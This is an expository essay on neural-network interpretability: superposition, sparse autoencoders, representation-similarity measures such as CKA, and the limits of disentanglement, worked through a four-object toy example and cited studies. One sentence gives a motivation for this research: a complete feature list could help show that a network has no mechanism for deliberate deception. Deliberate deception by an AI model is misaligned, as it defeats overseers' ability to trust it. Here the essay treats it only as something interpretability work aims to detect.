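# Crisp, human-like and shared representations in neural networks: three properties and what safety arguments need from each

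## What a representation is, and three properties it can have

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new list forward. Researchers call these numbers *activations* and each position in the list a *unit* (or neuron). A network's *representation* of an input is the pattern of activations it produces internally for that input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but nobody decides what the internal activations should stand for. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they stand for in trained networks.

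Hopes for that field often treat three separate claims as one: that a representation separates cleanly into parts, that the parts match concepts people already have, and that different networks end up with the same parts. All three would be true if the world had natural divisions and both people and networks picked them up. But a toy case with four coloured shapes is enough to show that most of the claims are distinct.

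### Features, directions and superposition

A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to some property of the input. Sometimes it is a single unit, as with the units in early layers of vision networks that respond to curves and little else. More often it is a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as a sum of these directions. If features $f_1, f_2, \dots$ are present with strengths $x_{f_1}, x_{f_2}, \dots$, the vector is $x_{f_1}W_{f_1} + x_{f_2}W_{f_2} + \dots$, where each $W$ is the direction for one feature. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers standing for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

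Deciding which properties count as features is harder, and Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without committing firmly to any. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would qualify, and that looks like a mixture of two features. It could be a property that people understand, but a network that predicts protein folding may use some chemical structure that nobody understands yet. The third definition, which they use as a working choice, is a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. These definitions already involve all three of the claims above. The objection to mixtures is about clean separation, the second definition relies on human concepts, and the word "reliably" in the third assumes that different networks would learn the same features.

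Directions may also be too narrow a notion of representation. Engels, Michaud and colleagues define a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional if it cannot be split into smaller features that are independent or never occur together. They report finding candidates in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Single directions are enough for what follows.

A layer with $m$ units can have at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but the input usually has far more than $m$ properties worth recording. In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. High-dimensional spaces can fit many such features because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The overlap causes interference: when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active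 too. This rarely matters if most features are absent from most inputs.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a very small network that squeezes $n$ inputs through $m$ hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They gave it five features of unequal importance and two hidden units. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) takes the same network with equally important features and describes the regimes by $r$, the effective number of features represented. Up to $r = m$, the directions can stay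 perpendicular. Between $m$ and $n$ they have to overlap, and some features still go missing. At $r = n$ the network represents every feature. In either of the overlapping regimes a single unit will tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes inspecting units one at a time a poor method.

Two tools get around this. The first is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read one labelled property from the activations. For example, in *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained logistic regressions on one language model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then applied the same probes to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time on the new models, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the part of the activations that the probe relied on changed between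 1.5% and 5.5% of the answers. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. The second tool, changing a feature and observing the output, tests for *causal use*, meaning that the network's output depends on the feature.

A probe needs labels, so it only finds what somebody thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs none. It is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form:

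$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(z).$$

The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary, and $z$ records how strongly each entry is active. The loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and its $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ term penalizes activity. Some versions drop the activity penalty and keep only the few most active entries. The main experiment, on one layer of GPT-2, used a dictionary of 16,384 entries, of which 64 could be active at a time. Autoencoders that started from different random seeds did not all find the same entries.

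### The three properties

*Crispness* is the degree to which a representation splits into separate features, each representing one thing, with few active at once. It combines sparsity and disentanglement. A representation is *sparse* if few features are active for any given input, and *disentangled* if it has one feature per underlying factor of variation, such as an object's position or the lighting in a picture. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) uses a strict version of disentanglement in which single neurons respond to single factors. Research on sparsity and disentanglement developed in separate literatures with different assumptions about networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) points out that work on dictionaries assumes more features than dimensions, while work on disentanglement generally assumes as many or fewer. Researchers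 can measure sparsity from the activations alone, by counting the active entries or adding up their absolute values (the $\ell_1$ norm, the usual penalty in a sparse autoencoder), but to measure disentanglement they also need a list of the true factors.

*Human-likeness* is the degree to which features, or the similarities between inputs, match concepts people have. The two senses need separate tests. For features, the test is whether some unit or direction corresponds to a concept such as redness. For similarities, it is whether inputs that people judge alike also get similar activations. Both tests require someone to supply a standard from outside the network.

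*Agreement between models* is the similarity of the representations of different networks at one time, by a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because the answer depends on it heavily. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the most common one for neural networks, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Their idea was to avoid comparing units across networks at all. One first measures, inside each network separately, how similar every pair of inputs is, and then compares the two tables of similarities. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit of the first network, and $Y$ the same for the second network, on the same inputs in the same order. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

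$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{T}Y\|_F}.$$

Here $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. For each pair of units, one from each network, the numerator multiplies their activations on each input, adds up the products and squares the total. It then sums these squares over all pairs. The denominator cancels out the overall size of the activations. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of an angle between the two tables of similarities. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and stays the same if either representation is rotated or uniformly rescaled. A second measure, *mutual nearest neighbours*, is the share of each input's closest neighbours that two representations have in common.

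*Convergence* is the further claim that agreement between models grows as they become larger or more capable. Two networks can agree closely without any such trend, so one comparison cannot show convergence, however high the score. A family of models can also be converging while agreement between its members is still poor. Kornblith and colleagues found a trend of this kind when they showed that wider networks learned more similar representations. Usama and Chang summarise a much broader version, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks with different architectures, training objectives and data grow more alike as they scale.

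People interested in safety care about crispness because, as Elhage and colleagues argue, a complete list of a network's features would be a large step towards showing that it contains no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception. They care about human-likeness because someone has to recognise the features on the list, and about agreement between models because it determines whether an understanding of one network carries over to the next.

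### Four objects and five networks

Take a red triangle, a red square, a blue triangle and a blue square. Write colour as $a$, with $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, and shape as $b$, with $+1$ for a triangle and $-1$ for a square. Five networks process the same four objects and produce these activations:

| Object | A: $(a, b)$ | B: A rotated by 30° | C: $\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\right)$ | D: $ab$ | E: $(a, ab)$ |
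|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | (1, 1) | (0.37, 1.37) | (1.41, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Red square | (1, −1) | (1.37, −0.37) | (0, 1.41) | −1 | (1, −1) |
| Blue triangle | (−1, 1) | (−1.37, 0.37) | (0, −1.41) | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) | (−0.37, −1.37) | (−1.41, 0) | 1 | (−1, 1) |

Network A is the textbook ideal, with one unit for colour and one for shape.

Network B holds the same information turned through 30 degrees. Its first unit is $0.87a - 0.5b$ and its second is $0.5a + 0.87b$. Add 0.87 times the first to 0.5 times the second and the shape terms cancel, leaving exactly $a$, so a linear probe reads colour without error. No single unit carries colour alone. For red objects the first unit gives 0.37 or 1.37, depending on shape. (Its sign does still match the colour, because 30 degrees is a mild rotation. At 45 degrees even that is gone.)

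Network C is the 45-degree case, with one axis flipped. Only one unit is non-zero for each object, so C is sparser than A. Its first unit is positive for the red triangle, negative for the blue square and zero for the other two objects, so it matches neither colour nor shape.

Network D has one unit, which stores the product of colour and shape. The unit is $+1$ for the red triangle and the blue square, and $-1$ for the red square and the blue triangle. No everyday word picks out that grouping. Nothing can recover colour from D, because each value is shared by one red object and one blue one. Network E stores colour and the same product. It has the same four points as A, but with the two blue objects swapped.

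The CKA scores take little arithmetic. Every column in the table sums to zero, so there are no means to subtract. The sums of $a^2$, $b^2$ and $(ab)^2$ over the four objects are each 4. The sum of $a \times b$ is 0, and so are the sums of $a \times ab$ (which is just $b$) and $b \times ab$ (which is just $a$). For network A this gives $A^{T}A = 4I$, where $I$ is the two-by-two identity matrix, and $\|4I\|_F = \sqrt{16+16} = \sqrt{32}$. Networks B, C and E have the same value. For D it is 4. Then, with $R$ for the rotation that turns A into B:

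$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\|4R\|_F^2}{\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{32}} = \frac{32}{32} = 1$$

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,D) = \frac{0^2+0^2}{\sqrt{32}\times 4} = 0, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(D,D) = \frac{4^2}{4\times 4} = 1$$

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,E) = \frac{4^2+0^2+0^2+0^2}{\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{32}} = \frac{16}{32} = 0.5$$

Network C scores 1 against A for the same reason that B does. Networks A and E score 0.5 because they share one of their two features. Two copies of D score 1 against each other, even though nobody has a name for the feature they share.

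Linear CKA between A and D is zero even though the two are related. An object's colour and shape determine the product, but no weighted sum of them equals it, and linear CKA measures only relationships of that kind. The mismatch also appears in the tables of similarities. In A the red triangle is as far as possible from the blue square, while in D the two have identical activations.

### What the example shows about measurement

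Whether network B is crisp depends on whether one examines its units or its directions. Its units mix two attributes, but like A it has two directions at right angles that each carry one attribute. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on what the network does next with the units' values. If the next layer only multiplies them by a matrix, the rotation is harmless. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains this for a two-layer linear network. If the first layer's output is rotated by $O$ and the second layer's weights absorb $O^{-1}$, the function is unchanged, so one can learn little from an individual neuron. Elhage and colleagues call this a non-privileged basis and give as examples word embeddings and a transformer's residual stream (the running total that its layers read from and add to). When a nonlinear function acts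 on each unit separately, the units are special. This somewhat encourages features to align with them, though superposition can work against it.

Network C shows that a representation can be sparse without being disentangled. For each of the four objects, the sum of absolute activations, which an $\ell_1$ penalty would measure, is 2 in A, 1.73 in B and 1.41 in C. The sum of squares is 2 in every case, so the lower totals don't come from scaling down the activations. A method that looks for the description of these data with the smallest $\ell_1$ total will therefore pick C, whose units stand for combinations.

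Real sparse autoencoders do this on data of the same kind. The LessWrong post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* describes training a two-unit network on pairs of attributes, one from each of two sets, and then fitting autoencoders to its activations. In the first experiment the two attributes always had equal strength. Of five autoencoders, one recovered a single original attribute, and the rest of what they found was mostly pairs. When the strengths varied independently, the autoencoders found the pairs even more cleanly. Commenters objected that this was hardly a failure, since nothing in the activations marked the experimenter's preferred axes as the right ones. One of them worked out the cost, which comes to the same 2 against $\sqrt{2}$ as above, and the post's author accepted the criticism of the first dataset. (The comment also calls the diagonals the principal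 components of the data. That is loose, because these points vary equally in every direction. The argument from cost does not need it.)

The objection is slightly overstated for the four objects, because their data does give a reason to favour A. Colour and shape are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The two units of C are not independent, since whenever one is active the other is silent. An $\ell_1$ penalty does not account for this difference. Whittington and colleagues prove that if a linear representation of independent factors has non-negative activations and minimises the average sum of squares at a fixed total variance, every neuron responds to at most one factor. When a neuron mixes factors, they can all lower its activation at once, so it needs a larger constant added to stay non-negative. For the networks here, shifting each unit up until its minimum is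 zero gives an average sum of squares of 4 for A, 5.73 for B and 6 for C, which is the reverse of the $\ell_1$ order. In Whittington and colleagues' simulations, non-negativity and low energy also produced disentangled units, while sparsity constraints did not.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), sparsity can identify the original axes when examples tend to activate one coordinate at a time, because most rotations then make the representation less sparse. The four objects violate this condition completely, since each has both a colour and a shape. Suppose instead that only a fraction $p$ of objects have both attributes and the rest have just one. The average sparsity penalty is then $1 + p$ on A's axes and still $\sqrt{2}$ on C's, so it is lower on A's axes when $p$ is below about 0.41. Whether a sparse method recovers "red" and "triangle" or "red triangle" therefore depends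 on how often the two occur together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists this same conjunction among the known failures of sparse autoencoders when factors frequently co-occur.

*Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning* (2023) combines sparsity with a penalty that pushes different tasks to reuse the same features. Across 15 models trained on simple synthetic images with increasing penalties, the strength of the penalty correlated very closely with a standard disentanglement score (0.947). The paper concludes that enforcing sparsity alone is not enough.

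Networks A, B and C also show the limits of CKA. Each pair scores 1, although A's units are maximally crisp and those of B and C are not. CKA ignores rotation by design, so it cannot detect whether units are crisp. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a rotation should not count as a difference between networks, because it preserves the distances between inputs and because training from the usual random starting weights treats rotated activations no differently. Most of the popular alternatives have the same limitation, as Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance*. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the rationale from neuroscience, where researchers comparing populations of neurons often care more about the geometry of the responses than about what any one neuron does.

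Researchers who do care about single neurons can match them one by one. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early attempt, reordered one network's units to align them with another's. Khosla and Williams extend the idea to networks of different sizes by letting one unit split its match among several. For networks of equal size, their score is the average correlation between units under the best one-to-one pairing. It is 1 for A with itself, 0.87 for A with B and 0.71 for A with C, so the rotation now affects the score. The score still doesn't measure crispness, because two copies of B, whose units are all mixed, also score 1. A measure of this type can show that networks share axes, but a separate check is needed to tell whether each axis carries one thing.

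*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) calls two networks *weakly* aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one representation into the other, and *strongly* aligned if the individual axes match up to reordering and rescaling. A and B are only weakly aligned, and applying a nonlinear function to both networks can break even that. After ReLU, the activations of A become (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), while those of B become (0.37, 1.37), (1.37, 0), (0, 0.37) and (0, 0). In A, the first and fourth points now have the same sum as the second and third. Any linear map plus a constant would preserve that equality, but it doesn't hold in B, so the networks are no longer weakly aligned. The core of Yamins and Nayebi's theorem is the reverse: if two networks stay weakly aligned across adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of every unit's nonlinearity, then their axes must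 match. Axes that match can still be mixed, as the two copies of B show.

### The eight combinations

With each property either present or absent there are eight cases, and small networks like these can supply an example of every one. Since agreement takes two networks, each row of the table below is a pair. Yes-or-no answers need fixed criteria, and these are the ones used:

- A pair is crisp if each unit in both networks carries one attribute or one product of attributes, with no mixing.
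- It is human-like, in the feature sense, if a linear probe can read everyday attributes exactly and finds no unnamed products beside them. A network like E, which stores one of each, falls in between.
- It agrees if linear CKA is 1 and disagrees if CKA is 0.5 or lower.

Four rows need only colour and shape. The other four need a third attribute, size, written $c$ ($+1$ for large, $-1$ for small), which makes eight objects. Colour and shape have only one product, $ab$, so two networks cannot differ in which unnamed features they store, and neither can mix two of them. Adding size gives four products, $ab$, $ac$, $bc$ and $abc$. Size also allows two mixed but human-like networks to differ. If each stores two of the three attributes at equal strength, they still share one, so their score falls only to 0.5. A fourth attribute would let them share none, which would bring the score to 0.

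The table's verdicts on crispness are based on individual units. If they were based on directions, every network in the table would pass. A network would fail both tests only if it used superposition, for example by representing colour, shape and size in two units along directions 120 degrees apart. No weighted sum of those units recovers any attribute exactly, because a large red triangle and a small blue square both produce (0, 0).

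| Crisp (units) | Human-like (features) | Agree | First network | Second network | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | $(a, b)$ | $(a, b)$ | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | $a$ alone | $b$ alone | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | $ab$ alone | $ab$ alone | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | $ab$ alone | $ac$ alone | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | $(a, b)$ rotated by 30° | $(a, b)$ rotated by 45° | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | $(a, b)$ rotated by 30° | $(a, c)$ rotated by 30° | 0.5 |
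| No | No | Yes | $(ab, ac)$ rotated by 30° | $(ab, ac)$ rotated by 45° | 1 |
| No | No | No | $(ab, ac)$ rotated by 30° | $(bc, abc)$ rotated by 30° | 0 |

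## Crispness: whether a network's features can be separated cleanly

It is easy to judge whether the small networks above are crisp, because their formulas show what each unit stores. A trained language model has no such formulas, so researchers work from its activations, using a tool, usually a sparse autoencoder, that turns them into a list of directions. The claim that a tool can write the activations as a sparse sum is different from the claim that the network computes with separable features, though the two are easy to confuse.

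The second claim is much weaker. An autoencoder with four dictionary entries can assign one to each of the four coloured shapes. It then reconstructs network A's activations perfectly with only one entry active at a time, even though A has one unit for colour, one for shape and nothing that represents a red triangle.

### What the sparsity term rewards

Sparse autoencoder training does not depend on how the network's later layers use the activations, whether sparsity comes from an $\ell_1$ penalty or a fixed number of active entries (the TopK version). Training favors an entry that reduces reconstruction error or total activity, even if the network does not use that entry's direction as a unit.

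The size of the dictionary affects how strongly this favours combinations, as it did with network C. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, consider a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six entries can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so two are active for any object. With nine entries, it can have one for each combination, so only one is active. Fixing the number of active entries also favours combinations, because representing a blue square with one entry instead of two leaves the other available for something else. Changing the dictionary's size does not help when two features always occur together in the data, because no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions (*From Approximation to Emergence*).

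Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding an entry improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, the entry carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the combined dictionary was representing the same thing twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut (it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). They counted an entry as new if its cosine with every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. When they compared the dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 entries, 657 of the larger dictionary's entries were new. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a cosine of only about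 0.3 with it.

The larger dictionary's other entries overlapped with ones the smaller dictionary already had, and some resembled several of those at once, as an entry for "blue square" would resemble entries for "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It used about four entries to represent each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, German, words starting with a capital E and a few others. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct original from five options 73% of the time.

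They conclude that no single dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible features. The evidence is strong that small dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker that the entries of large ones can be divided, because the parts come from a second sparse autoencoder with the same biases as the first and account for only 55% of the variance in the entries' directions.

### Why disentanglement needs assumptions

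One might hope that enough data would settle which description is the right one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that in general it cannot. Suppose that two or more independent factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$, such as the size and brightness of an object, generate the data, and that their joint density is $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$, from the possible factor values onto themselves, for which

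$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \;\text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u, \qquad P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u) \;\text{ for all } u.$$

The first condition means that $f$ mixes all the factors together, so changing any one of the old factors changes all of the new ones. The second means that the new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, so they are also independent of one another.

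The proof uses the fact that a Gaussian cloud with equal spread in every direction looks the same after any rotation. It first replaces each factor by its rank, meaning the probability of getting that value or a lower one, which makes every factor uniform between 0 and 1. It then stretches each factor into a standard bell curve, so that together they form such a cloud. Next, it rotates the cloud using a matrix with no zero entries, which makes every new coordinate a blend of all the old ones. Finally, it undoes the stretching and the ranking.

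For example, let size and brightness both be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the rotation be 45 degrees. An object with both factors at 0.5 sits at the centre of the cloud and doesn't move. If its size rises to 0.84 and its brightness stays at 0.5, its bell-curve values are about (1, 0). The rotation turns these into (0.7, 0.7), and undoing the first two steps gives (0.76, 0.76). Changing only the size therefore changes both factors in the new description.

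A learner trained only on images of the objects cannot distinguish these descriptions, because both produce the same images at the same frequencies. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one description is entangled with respect to the other.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement requires assumptions about both the model and the data. Linearity is a powerful assumption. They cite an older result that independent sources can be identifiable from a linear mixture if the sources are not Gaussian. No such result holds in general for nonlinear mixtures. A sparse autoencoder assumes that activations are linear sums of directions and that few directions are active at once, so the impossibility theorem doesn't rule out that it could recover a network's features. But a low loss doesn't show that a given network satisfies those assumptions.

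In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues tested the assumptions built into the methods of the time by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. They used six methods that compress an image to ten numbers and encourage those numbers to vary independently. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors. A longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a model can count as disentangled on one score but not on another.

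### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Seeds matter for sparse autoencoders too. To measure how much, Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 autoencoder 96 times on layer 7 of the network. All 96 saw the same activations in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. Take one of them as the anchor, and let $e_i^{(0)}$ be the direction of its entry $i$. The entry's *reappearance rate* is the share of the other $N = 95$ dictionaries that contain a similar direction:

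$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}.$$

The mean rate was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of entries were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a fairly loose match. In the four-shapes example, A's colour axis and C's first axis (the one that is positive only for red triangles) have a cosine of 0.707, so they would count as a match. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. But the threshold can still pair features that a person would describe differently. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that stricter values lowered the stable share but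 did not change how the types of autoencoder ranked.

The autoencoder's reconstruction depends mostly on the stable entries. Unstable entries are active less often, at 0.18% of text positions against 0.44%, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable entries for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable entries still barely reduced *explained variance*, the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces, while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. GPT-2's ability to predict the next word showed the same pattern when they put the damaged reconstruction back into the network.

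Stable and unstable entries also respond to different things. Typical descriptions of unstable entries are "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and "words starting with 'El' or 'el'". Stable entries respond to, for example, the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable entries and 11% of the descriptions of stable entries. GPT-5 could identify an entry's group from its description alone with 88% accuracy.

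If an entry fails to reappear, its direction may be missing from the new dictionary, or the new autoencoder may have split the same region along different axes, as networks A and B do with colour and shape. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the second explanation. The subspace that best captured the unstable directions of one run also captured those of other runs accurately. They then built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a shared plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds found the 80 almost every time but the 20 only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces covered by the learned directions still overlapped more than they would by chance.

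This shows that ambiguity about axes is enough to produce the pattern but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't prove that every unstable entry in a real model arises this way. The analogy is also loose, because the artificial plane takes up 2 of 32 dimensions, while the unstable directions in GPT-2 have an effective dimension of around 60% of the space (about 80% for stable ones). Sharing a region that large is weaker agreement than sharing a plane.

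More training reduces the instability but doesn't remove it, and the unstable share levels off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Changing the type of autoencoder reduces it far more. With an $\ell_1$ penalty and a similar number of active entries, only 0.3% of entries were unstable and 81% were stable, though explained variance fell from 89% to 83%. These figures come from the same layer of the same network, so the share of stable features cannot depend on the network alone.

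Gerasimov and colleagues also found a way to increase stability. They pooled entries from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with the ones that reappeared most often. After brief training, it matched the standard autoencoder on explained variance and had more stable entries. During that training, however, some entries drifted towards directions that reappear less often, so those directions must be of some use for reconstruction.

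### Why the overlap figures differ

The average reappearance rate is also the expected share of entries that two runs have in common, so it can be compared with results from pairs of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also varied only the seed but found much less overlap. The autoencoders shared 42% of entries for one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B.

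| Study | What differs between dictionaries | Network | Rule for a match | Entries matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | GPT-2 | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Pythia-160M | Encoder and decoder agree on the counterpart, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Llama 3 8B | As above | 30% |
| Leask and colleagues | Dictionary size (1,536 against 768) | GPT-2 | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 57% |
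| Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* | Training data (50 million tokens against 500 million) | Gemma 2 2B | Encoder and decoder agree on the counterpart, both cosines at least 0.7 | 29% |

Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter because it also compares encoder weights, which determine when an entry becomes active. It pairs entries one to one, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues let several entries share a counterpart. The difference in pairing hardly matters, since each team tried the other's pairing method and got nearly the same matches.

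The size of the dictionary matters more. The GPT-2 autoencoders had about 16,000 entries, the Pythia ones about 33,000 and the Llama ones about 131,000, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. Allowing more entries to be active also lowers the overlap. Longer training raises it, and the Pythia autoencoders saw eight times as many tokens as the main GPT-2 ones, so training time cannot explain why the Pythia ones overlap less. Paulo and Belrose also cite earlier work that found over 90% overlap on GPT-2. That work used smaller dictionaries and an $\ell_1$ penalty, and the GPT-2 results above suggest that both would raise the overlap.

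Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up the activations but shouldn't be read as a list of the features the model really uses. They attribute the differences between runs to the loss function, which has many local optima, so training from different starting points can end at different optima. If they are right, a network could be perfectly crisp and still give different dictionaries on different runs.

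Ghosh and colleagues tested how much data an autoencoder needs by training autoencoders on small budgets and comparing each with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one TopK-style type on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matched entries rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller budgets, so an autoencoder can reproduce the activations almost as well as another while using mostly different directions. These figures count an entry as matched only if its encoder and decoder give the same counterpart and the cosines reach 0.7. Without the cosine requirement, the shares are 67%, 80% and 83%, but the paired entries may have little in common. In one pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the first entry responded to medical topics and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

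These figures may overstate how much independent runs would share. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper prints, the entry has the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of entries, that would be very unlikely if the two autoencoders had started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that all started from the same seed.

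Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under four conditions, an autoencoder trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually find the same features as one trained on all of it. One condition is that every optimal solution contains the same features, though possibly in a different order. The result therefore requires the features to be *identifiable*, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine them up to harmless changes.

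### Good descriptions of a random network

Another common argument for crispness is that many entries can be described coherently. Researchers show a language model the passages that activate an entry, ask it for a description, and test whether the description predicts the entry's activity on new passages. For many entries, it predicts well. The argument is that if the network had no clean features, there would be nothing coherent to describe.

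Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this argument by fitting sparse autoencoders to Pythia models of many sizes, some trained and some with random weights. In many settings, the random networks got scores similar to the trained ones for both descriptions and reconstruction. This is probably because text itself has a lot of structure, and a random network preserves some of it. If the word "lock" produces a distinctive pattern of activations, an autoencoder can have an entry for "lock" even if the network has learned nothing about locks.

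A high score therefore needs a baseline. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same procedure on a randomised network, and also measuring how abstract the features are. Only the amount by which the trained network's score exceeds the random network's can count as evidence about what training added. The control should keep everything else fixed, including the architecture, the text and the autoencoder's settings, because each affects the scores.

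The stability test does better under this control. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable entries fell sharply across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Most entries became unstable, although many still had good descriptions. Stable entries in the trained model therefore depend on something that training produced. Paulo and Belrose's results also show that the two tests are not interchangeable. In one Pythia run, they found an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but its best match in a second run had a similarity of only 0.10.

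### Separating the network from the tool

Even a feature that is stable, absent from random networks and easy to describe might not be one of the parts the network computes with. Suppose a network F has one unit for each of the four coloured shapes. It works out colour by adding its two red units and subtracting its two blue ones, and works out shape in the same way. F gives the same answers as network A on these objects, but its internals are fractured: no single part represents red. If F's red-triangle unit fails, F can no longer give the colour of red triangles but is still right about red squares, whereas if A's colour unit fails, A can no longer give the colour of any of the four objects but can still give their shapes.

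A dictionary with one entry per object reconstructs both networks exactly, but it describes only F correctly. Deleting an entry doesn't reveal this difference. In both networks, deleting the entry for red triangles sets the activations for red triangles to zero and doesn't change the activations for other objects.

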